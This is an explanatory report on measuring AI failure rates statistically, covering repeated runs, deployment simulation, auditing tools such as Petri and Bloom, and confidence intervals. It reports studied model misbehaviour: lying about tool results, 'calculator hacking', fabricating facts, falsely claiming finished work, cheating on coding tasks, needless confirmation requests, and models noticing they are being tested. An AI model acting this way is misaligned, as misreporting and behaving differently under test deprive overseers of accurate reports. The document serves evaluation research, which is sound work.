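# Statistical evaluation of AI behaviour in place of pass-fail tests

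## Why one passed test says little about a model's behaviour

Statistical evaluation tests AI models by measuring how often a behaviour occurs, whereas an ordinary test checks once whether it occurs. An evaluator puts a model into many situations, repeats them, counts the bad responses and reports a rate with its uncertainty. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long stated their safety targets as probabilities. Software developers mostly have not, because simpler pass-fail tests work for most software.

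A pass-fail test runs a program on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. For example, a developer might test a function that adds sales tax by giving it a price of 100 and a rate of 20%, and checking that it returns 120. If it does, one pass is enough for that input, because the function will return 120 every time as long as nobody changes the code. Because the developer can also read the code, a few well-chosen inputs, such as a price of zero or a negative rate, can represent the rest. This reasoning assumes that the same input always gives the same result.

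A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it draws one token at random, weighted by the scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Output can vary in practice even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists regression suites, the sets of tests that developers keep and rerun on every new version, among the tools that rely on the false assumption that output is repeatable at this setting. The variation arises because computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. When a server processes several users' requests in one batch, that order changes with the shape of the batch. If two tokens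 have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first, and the text diverges from there. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also notes that, because of batching, an answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

A model's success can also depend on how a task is worded. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (models that act through tools, over many steps) the same tasks in five paraphrases each, then divided the success rate on the paraphrases by the success rate on the originals. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, shows ratios from 0.96 down to 0.76 across 15 agents, so the most affected agent succeeded about a quarter less often when only the wording changed.

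A developer also cannot test every possible input. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts just twenty tokens long. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try, and nobody can tell by reading a model's billions of parameters which few prompts would represent the rest.

### Scenarios, runs and rates

In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline uses an AI agent to handle refunds. Given the same request five times, the agent approves it three times and denies it twice, although the airline's policy allows the refund and nothing changes between attempts.

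The customer's message, the booking record and the policy text make up one *scenario*. Each fresh attempt by the agent is a *run*, and a run that ends in a wrongful denial is a *failure*. The *scenario failure probability* is the chance that a run of a fixed scenario fails. Two denials in five runs give a very rough estimate of 40%. The *failure rate* is the share of runs that fail over a stated population of scenarios, such as all the refund requests the airline receives in a month. If scenario *i* makes up a share *w_i* of those requests and fails with probability *p_i*, the failure rate is the sum of *w_i p_i* over all scenarios.

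A model that fails a scenario 5% of the time passes a single run 95% of the time. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *N* independent runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*. At a 5% failure rate, the chance of passing twenty in a row is 0.95^20, or 36%.

| Scenario failure probability | Passes 1 run | Passes 20 in a row | Passes 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 99% | 82% | 37% |
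| 0.1% | 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that fails 5% of runs passes a single test 95% of the time, so one pass barely distinguishes it from an agent that never fails. Over a million uses, the flawed agent fails about 50,000 times. A failed run is much more informative because it proves that the probability of failure is above zero, while a pass proves only that it is below one.

Running each scenario once also doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across all of them. One agent might fail every time on 5% of the scenarios and never on the others, while another might fail 5% of the time on every scenario. Both have a failure rate of 5%, and both would get about the same score from one run per scenario. The airline could find the scenarios that the first agent fails and route them to a human, but this wouldn't work for the second agent because it can fail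 on any scenario.

### What repeated runs have found

Keita Broadwater's *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) adapts a method from electronics, where engineers stress components to bring out faults early. Broadwater gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a public benchmark of safety risks, with five prompts from each of 18 categories such as fraud and weapons. All four models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the method is of more interest than the failure rates. A shallow round followed normal benchmark practice, with three runs per prompt at temperature zero. A deep round used 100 runs at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Another AI model graded every response.

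In the shallow round, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma scored almost the same (0.989 and 0.978), but in the deep round at temperature zero, GPT-OSS-20B failed in 7.8% of runs and Gemma in 19.5%. Every model failed some of the time even at temperature zero, and GPT-OSS-20B failed more often there (about 8%) than at 0.8 (about 3%).

The shallow and deep scores are not directly comparable, because the shallow score gives half credit to a response that neither refuses nor plainly helps with a harmful request, while the deep round counts the same response as a failure. This difference does not explain the whole gap. Under the shallow rule, the hundred-run data would give Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS-20B about 0.92. The number of runs cannot explain the rest, because an average over three runs and an average over a hundred estimate the same quantity, so there must be some other difference between the two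 rounds.

The comparison also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. If only harmful content counts, Gemma failed in 5.4% of runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 1.3%, a ratio of about four. Counting evasive non-refusals as well raises the ratio to eleven. Also counting gibberish, which GPT-OSS-20B produced in 6% of runs and Gemma never produced, lowers it to 2.5.

The companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), reports on the same four models, with about 225 prompts and the same schedule of runs and temperatures. With three runs per prompt, the mean failure rate was 14.4%, and 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failures. Under repeated sampling, models with similar benchmark scores differed up to twofold in failure probability, and for most prompts the estimate stabilised only after 20 to 50 runs. Broadwater concludes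 that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk. But the three-run data already showed a failure rate of 31.9% for one model and between 7% and 11% for the other three, so the benchmark-style score hid more of the difference between models than the small number of runs did.

In a later and much larger study, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave Qwen and Gemma 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts five times each, and then, in a separate experiment, 150 times each. Qwen's overall failure rate went from 7.50% to 7.54%, and Gemma's stayed at 0.63%. But the number of prompts that produced at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554 for Qwen and from 84 to 290 for Gemma. Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen had answered acceptably all five times, 790 produced at least one failure in the longer experiment.

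Running many scenarios a few times each can give a good estimate of the overall failure rate, but it cannot show that any single scenario is safe. Which of these an evaluator needs depends on the threat. For ordinary traffic, the overall rate gives the expected number of bad responses. But someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking, and a scenario that fails 5% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least once in twenty attempts.

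Gemma failed in 19.5% of runs on the 90 prompts and 0.63% of runs on the 5,694, with evasive answers counted as failures in both cases. The two studies used different prompts and temperatures. A failure rate means little unless it is reported with the scenarios and settings used to measure it.

### Reliability as more than a success rate

An AI agent can vary between runs in more than its final answer. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance for automated benchmark tests. The draft treated the number of trials per task as a setting to weigh against cost. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asked NIST to make repeated trials a basic requirement, because a single success may be luck. The comment drew on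 a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with over 500 benchmark runs, five runs of each task and twelve measures of reliability.

Their twelve measures fall into four groups.

| Group | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs of one task come out alike? | Outcome; types of action; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Does success survive small changes? | Tool faults; altered data formats; reworded requests |
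| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its results? | Calibration (80% confidence should mean 80% success); discrimination (more confidence in successes than in failures); Brier score, which combines both |
| Safety | How often does the agent break a rule, and how badly? | Compliance; severity of violations |

Outcome consistency is the measure most relevant to a single test. Each task scores (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate over repeated runs, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if the results split evenly. The refund agent with three approvals in five scores 0.04. An error in an earlier formula, published in the preprint that the comment to NIST cites, gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. Under the corrected formula, the 15 agents on the Princeton University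 tracker score between 0.55 and 0.87. For comparison, an agent would score 0.84 if three in four tasks each had the same result on every run and the rest split four to one.

The published study, which includes models from mid-2026, found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases while overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

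One could argue that reliability will improve as models do, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect. The most accurate agent in their results succeeded on 80% of tasks. As accuracy rises, the argument gets stronger for everyday use, but less so for a service with millions of users, where even a small failure rate affects many people.

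The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and the safety measures rely on an AI grader. Five runs per task will also usually miss rare failures, because a model that fails a task 1% of the time passes all five runs in 95% of cases. Consistency is not always desirable either, since a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time.

### Where pass-fail tests still belong

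A pass-fail test needs only one run and gives a result that is hard to dispute. No statistician is needed, because a build system can block the release whenever the test fails. Repeated runs cost more. In Broadwater's worked example, testing one model on 225 prompts costs about $0.06 with three runs per prompt and $0.95 with fifty. Both sums are small, but the same sixteenfold increase matters when each run takes an agent an hour or a human expert has to grade it. A single run also usually catches gross defects, since a scenario that fails 90% of the time has a 90% chance of failing on the first run.

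Pass-fail tests are the right tool for the deterministic parts of an AI product. Suppose the airline forbids refunds above $500 without a human's approval. If it writes that rule into the agent's instructions, the agent will break it at some rate. The airline can instead put the rule into ordinary code that sits between the agent and the payment system and rejects any larger sum the agent requests. This permission check rejects the same request every time, so a passed test of it is as informative as it would be for any other software.

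The all-must-pass rule works poorly when a developer applies it to the model itself. If a suite has 200 scenarios and each fails 1% of the time, the whole suite passes on only 13% of attempts. Developers will be tempted to rerun it until it passes, but a pass obtained that way is little evidence of how the model behaves. Official guidance has begun to move away from single trials. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It tells evaluators to run several trials per item, balance the number of trials against the budget, and report the uncertainty of the result. It also warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero.

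Statistical evaluation still leads to a yes-or-no release decision, but the decision rests on whether a measured rate, with a confidence interval (a range that allows for chance variation in the sample), meets a required minimum, rather than on one good response. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a closed pilot to real customers, and that these minimums should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when working unsupervised.

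To test the airline's refund agent, the evaluator first decides which refund requests the failure rate should describe, then draws scenarios from them and runs the agent on each. A grader marks the failures. Because graders make mistakes, the evaluator checks a sample of the marks, corrects the count, and uses it to calculate a failure rate and its interval. Failures too rare to appear in a practical number of runs need a separate estimate. Whenever the developer retrains the model, the evaluator measures again and compares the new version with the old. The airline then compares the upper end of the interval with the highest failure rate it has agreed to accept, and decides whether to release the agent.

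## Choosing the scenarios that a failure rate describes

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, produced hateful content in 5.7% of its responses to a set of difficult prompts and in 0.039% of its responses to ordinary ChatGPT users. Both figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff. The higher rate is unsurprising because the difficult prompts were real prompts that had already drawn bad responses from earlier models. Help with non-violent crime showed the opposite pattern, appearing in none of the responses to the difficult prompts but in about 0.011% of responses to ordinary users.

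A failure rate weights each scenario by its share *w_i* of the total, so changing the shares changes the rate even if the model stays the same. An evaluator therefore needs to state the *scenario population*, which is the situations the rate covers and how common each one is. For a chat product, that means naming the product, the dates, the users and whatever the evaluator left out. The rate also depends on whether the evaluator counts responses or conversations. Williams and colleagues count failures per response. A behaviour that occurs in 39 of 100,000 responses would occur in about 390 of 100,000 conversations if each conversation had ten responses and they failed independently.

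The airline from the earlier example can test its refund agent on several populations of requests. Last month's requests give the failure rate for ordinary business. A hundred edge cases that a manager invents give the rate for only those cases, which may still be worth knowing.

### Four sources of scenarios

| Source | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | How often will users meet this failure? | Private, and reflects past use |
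| Public chat logs | Roughly how often will users meet it, if the evaluator cannot see private traffic? | Old, with little use of tools |
| Scenarios written by AI models | Can the behaviour occur, and does one model show it more than another? | The designer chooses the mix |
| Adversarial sets | How does the model cope with difficult or hostile requests? | The rate does not carry over to ordinary use |

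Real traffic contains situations that no test designer thought of. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures become apparent only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, and describes a way to find them from users' responses. A new product has no traffic, so its developer must start from the nearest substitute. For the refund agent, that could be the airline's records of requests that human staff handled.

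An adversarial set collects prompts that are likely to cause failures. It suits harms so severe that even a single case matters, and it shows what a determined attacker might achieve. For example, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests from real traffic and on attacks by human red-teamers, who try to provoke failures. But an adversarial set can miss changes in everyday behaviour. In the data from Williams and colleagues, all four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% on the difficult prompts about extremism. In live traffic, the rate of extremist content per 100,000 responses was 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 for successive models.

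### Scenarios written by AI models

Some situations are too unusual to find in traffic, such as an agent coming across private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. AI models can write these scenarios in bulk. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, starts from *seeds*, short descriptions of a situation. For each seed, an "auditor" model invents a user, writes the system prompt (the standing instructions for the model under test) and holds a conversation, usually of up to 30 turns. It also simulates the results of any tools the tested model calls, and it can return to an earlier point and try a different approach. A "judge" model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as flattery or deception. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to make it independent of any AI developer. The current version, *Inspect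 Petri*, comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out a behaviour, and that this number is "largely arbitrary". The scores therefore do not estimate how often users will meet the behaviour. Adding fifty seeds that encourage flattery would probably raise a model's average flattery score, even though the model had not changed. Comparisons between models on the same seeds are more meaningful.

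Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool for studying a single behaviour in depth, looks more like a way to measure a failure rate. One model reads a description of the behaviour and works out what to look for, another writes scenarios, a third plays the user and the tools, and a judge scores each conversation. The *elicitation rate* is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Because the model playing the user adapts as it goes and keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of turns, this rate measures how often a persistent questioner gets the behaviour, and most users aren't trying to get it.

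Gupta and colleagues checked the tool on ten models that they had instructed to behave oddly, and it distinguished nine of them from the normal versions. The exception was a model instructed to promote itself, which the normal model did just as often. The scores depended heavily on which model played the user. A model instructed to grow steadily more peppy scored about six points above the normal model when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user, but only about one point above it when GPT-5 did. The scenarios also varied with the model that wrote them. When several models wrote political questions, Grok 4's leaned most towards the Democrats, while GPT-5's were largely neutral. For this reason, Meridian Labs tells users of *Petri Bloom*, the current version of the tool, to publish the full configuration with any result. *Petri Bloom* includes 20 ready-made behaviours, and its judge also scores each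 scenario for realism.

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, built a large set of this kind for AI agents. Human experts wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 types of risk, GPT-5.4 expanded each group to about a hundred candidates, and a filter kept the best 60. Adding the experts' seven gives 67 per type and 1,072 in total. In each scenario, an attacker model pressures the agent to do something it shouldn't, such as closing a building permit while a fire inspection is still pending. The 12 agents failed 47.1% of the time on average. This average gives every type of risk the same weight, although some must be far more common than others in real work. The figure is useful for comparing agents, but it does not imply that an agent at work would fail in half its tasks.

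### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation takes its scenarios from conversations that have already happened. Williams and colleagues describe five steps.

1. The developer picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeps each conversation up to that message, and deletes the rest. What remains is a *prefix*.
2. The new model writes the next response to each prefix, in a set-up as close as possible to the live product.
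3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each behaviour, and grades the responses. The share that fails is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer grades real traffic with the same instructions and compares the results with the forecast.

A uniform sample approximately reproduces the shares *w_i*. If 3% of messages ask about medicines, about 3% of the sample will too, so the unweighted share of failures estimates the failure rate. The method simulates only one response per conversation, so it leaves out any change in how users react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

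The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models, and removed identifying details first. It excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, coding agents, traffic from other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file. The resulting rates therefore cover only part of what people do with these models.

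Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and nine are kinds of misaligned conduct, such as lying about a tool's results. GPT-5 graded every response, so its grading mistakes affect both the forecasts and the outcomes.

The strongest test was a set of frozen forecasts for GPT-5.4. The team registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

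### How the forecasts compared with live traffic

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast and actual rates for 60 combinations of behaviour and release. Only 20 of the 60 forecasts were blind. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7.

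The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others, and any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate well with the outcome. A calculation from the published GPT-5.4 figures gives a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2.

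A release decision depends more on whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Among disallowed-content behaviours whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) across three releases. The difficult prompts that OpenAI had been using for launch decisions predicted it correctly in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of their six misses were the extremism scores stuck at zero. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

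Overall, the blind forecasts did not beat the assumption of no change. The score penalises a forecast for making the observed result improbable. If *N* responses contain *K* failures and the forecast rate is *p*, the penalty per response is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*. The simulation had a lower penalty than the no-change assumption for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher, and a test for improvement found no evidence of any (p-value 0.66). Five behaviours show how mixed the results were.

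| Failures per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser tool to do a sum while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. A developer relying on it would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it tripled.

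The overall result depends on a few behaviours. Without calculator hacking and fabricated facts, the simulation would have been more accurate than the assumption of no change. Without lying about tools as well, which was its best forecast, it would again have been slightly less accurate.

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. For behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than that forecast in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 3 of 9 for the rest. This is encouraging because large changes matter most. But a developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change, so it can't rely on the simulation only for those.

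The simulation did better in the comparison with the difficult prompts, where it was ahead on 6 of 9 behaviours (*p* = 0.047). The team does not count this result as confirmatory, because they had to correct an error in the rival estimates after seeing the outcomes.

The audit for unknown misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit, run later on simulated responses, would have caught it before release. The behaviour was fairly common, so this is little evidence that the audit would catch subtler ones. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages, which needs other techniques.

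### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated set-up differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, on prefixes from its own traffic. Since these prefixes came from conversations people had with the new model, any remaining difference from the live rate comes from the set-up.

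The full error is the product of two ratios:

forecast ÷ live rate = (rate on old prefixes ÷ rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes ÷ live rate)

The first ratio measures the change in traffic, and the second measures the fault in the set-up. These two effects can cancel out. If the change in traffic doubles an estimate and the fault in the set-up halves it, the forecast is exactly right by luck.

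The largest errors came mostly from the simulation's set-up. With a perfect set-up, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating responses and the live product's, which they have since fixed. A developer can fix a fault in its own software more easily than it can predict what its users will do. It can also look for such faults before a release by simulating the current model on that model's own traffic. If the simulated rate of a behaviour is far from the known rate, the forecast for that behaviour in the new model deserves little trust.

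However, the study was an easy test of changes in traffic, because the four models were closely related and appeared in the same product within eight months. A new tool or a much more capable model could bring in conversations unlike any in the old logs. Even in this period, the rates of many behaviours varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. That may be a reason to sample only the most recent weeks, but OpenAI was also changing the system prompt then, so the cause of the variation is unclear.

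### A public substitute for private logs

Outside researchers usually cannot see private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, could substitute for them. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. The team took 100,000 of these conversations, had each newer model rewrite the final response, and compared the failure rates with those in live ChatGPT traffic.

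Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model's private reasoning also helps graders recognise deception, but outsiders cannot read it. Without it, the average error for misaligned conduct rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

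Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that it did much worse on six behaviours typical of agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains little work with tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that the same post gives for all eight kinds of misaligned conduct, since the six are among the eight. The two figures must come from different ways of averaging, so the 37 is better evidence that the errors are larger than it is of the size of the difference.

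A public set also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag any response it considered misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published Petri scores, and the two measures ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). This is surprising, because Petri tests for serious misconduct in invented situations, while most WildChat conversations are mundane. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may measure general safety, or that ordinary faults such as overcompliance may drive Petri's averages too. Newer models also did better on both measures, and that trend alone would make the rankings similar.

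### Simulating the tools

An agent's task is harder to replay than a chat. The agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files, websites and servers that have changed since. The developer can't safely connect the new model to live systems instead, because it might do the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another AI model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could look up the original run, so the new agent got the same result if it made the same call as the old one. The simulator also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some network services.

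To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. When the simulation used none of the four aids, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic, the rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones. A stronger model might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The study also gives forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, but does not report the live rates needed to test them.

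OpenAI has since used the method on later models. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate describes only situations that look like tests, and any guarantee based on that rate has the same limitation. Williams and colleagues measured this *evaluation awareness* in GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI gives a figure of 5.1% for the replayed conversations in simulated deployment, so the copy labelled them as tests about as often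 as it did real conversations.

The traditional tests included public coding problems, mathematics competitions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. The detector mostly relied on obvious features of format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

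A detector that recognises a test when asked shows that the clues are there, but the model under test may not notice them or act on them. The team therefore also searched GPT-5.2's own reasoning. The model wrote that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test runs. It reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the alignment test runs. On every measure, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. These counts may miss awareness that the model never writes down in its reasoning.

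Developers of invented scenarios have been trying to make them more realistic. Petri 2.0 added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and its developers revised the seeds by hand. Together, these changes cut by a median of 47.3% the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested. However, the revised seeds surround the temptation to misbehave with mundane details, and some models overlooked it, so their lower scores for acting without instructions may not reflect greater caution.

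Real materials also make tests more realistic. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. A measure of how often its transcripts pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on their coding tasks did not change significantly, so the more realistic test led to the same conclusion, at least for this behaviour. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* goes further and runs the tested model inside the real software of products such as Claude Code. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) has the auditor write several versions of each message, and another model compares each new version with the best one so far.

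### Sampling risky topics more heavily

Most runs in a uniform sample of traffic come from conversations where nothing is likely to go wrong. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that plain random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of a failure rate, but a noisy one when failures are rare. *Stratified sampling* divides the population into groups, samples each group separately, and weights each group's failure rate by the group's true share of the population. Evaluators can therefore take many more runs from the risky groups without distorting the final rate.

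Suppose that 2% of the airline's refund requests involve a death or a medical emergency, where the policy allows exceptions that the agent often misses. The airline can do 10,000 runs. A plain random sample would contain only about 200 of these requests, so the airline instead uses 5,000 runs on them and 5,000 on all the others.

| Group | True share | Runs | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
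|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or medical emergency | 2% | 5,000 | 250 | 5% | 0.1% |
| All other requests | 98% | 5,000 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.0196% |

The agent failed in 251 of 10,000 runs, or 2.51%, but that figure describes a population in which half of all customers have had an emergency. Weighting each group by its true share gives 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.02% = 0.12%, about one-twentieth as high. If these are the true rates, chance typically puts the estimate off by about 0.02 percentage points, and a plain random sample would need about 28,000 runs to be as precise. The airline also gets a good separate estimate for emergencies, which it may care about more than the average.

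Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the single failure in the large group. Each failure there counts 49 times as much as one among the emergencies, so a second failure there would have raised the overall rate from 0.12% to 0.14%. If the airline wanted only the overall rate, it should have put fewer runs into emergencies. The best number of runs for each group is proportional to the group's share multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's failure rate. Here, about 24% of the runs would go to emergencies. The airline doesn't know *p* in advance, but a small pilot study can give a rough value.

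In practice, a classifier would probably sort the requests, and it will make mistakes. These mistakes do not bias the result if the airline measures the 2% share with the same classifier and samples at random within each group. A poor classifier only reduces the benefit, because more of the risky requests end up in the large group. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating.

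The airline can also use the group rates to forecast the overall failure rate for a different population without running the agent again. If a flu epidemic raised the share of emergencies from 2% to 6%, the overall failure rate would rise from 0.12% to 0.32%, as long as the rate within each group stayed the same.

Adversarial sets usually cannot be corrected in this way, because nobody knows what share of real traffic their prompts represent. Williams and colleagues had to fit a line for each behaviour through the results of only three earlier models to turn the difficult prompts into a forecast for GPT-5.4. For help with non-violent crime, the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 11.4.

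## Estimating a failure rate and its uncertainty

Suppose the airline tests its refund agent on 2,000 requests, chosen at random from last month's traffic, with one run of each. The grader marks 80 runs as failures, so the estimated failure rate is 80 ÷ 2,000, or 4%. Another 2,000 requests would probably have produced a slightly different count. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this chance difference. For *k* failures in *n* independent runs, with p̂ = *k*/*n*, the formula is

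SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂) / *n*)

For an estimated failure rate of 4% from 2,000 runs, the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,000), or 0.44 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 3.1% to 4.9%. The 95% means that if the whole study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

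The calculation takes one line of code, but most evaluators skip it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of over 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

### When the simple interval misleads

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is a poor approximation when there are few failures. With no failures, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and wrongly implies certainty that the airline's agent never fails. With a few failures, the lower end can fall below zero. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how well language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 3 safety failures in 90 cases with Claude models. The simple formula gives an interval from −0.4% to 7.0%, while the exact method used in the study gives 0.7% to 9.4%. The simple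 formula's low upper end is more dangerous than its obviously wrong negative lower end, because it makes the models look safer than the data can show.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true rates. With 100 runs, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and coverage is much worse near zero. If the true failure rate is 1%, 37% of hundred-run tests have no failures, and the interval misses the true rate in all of them.

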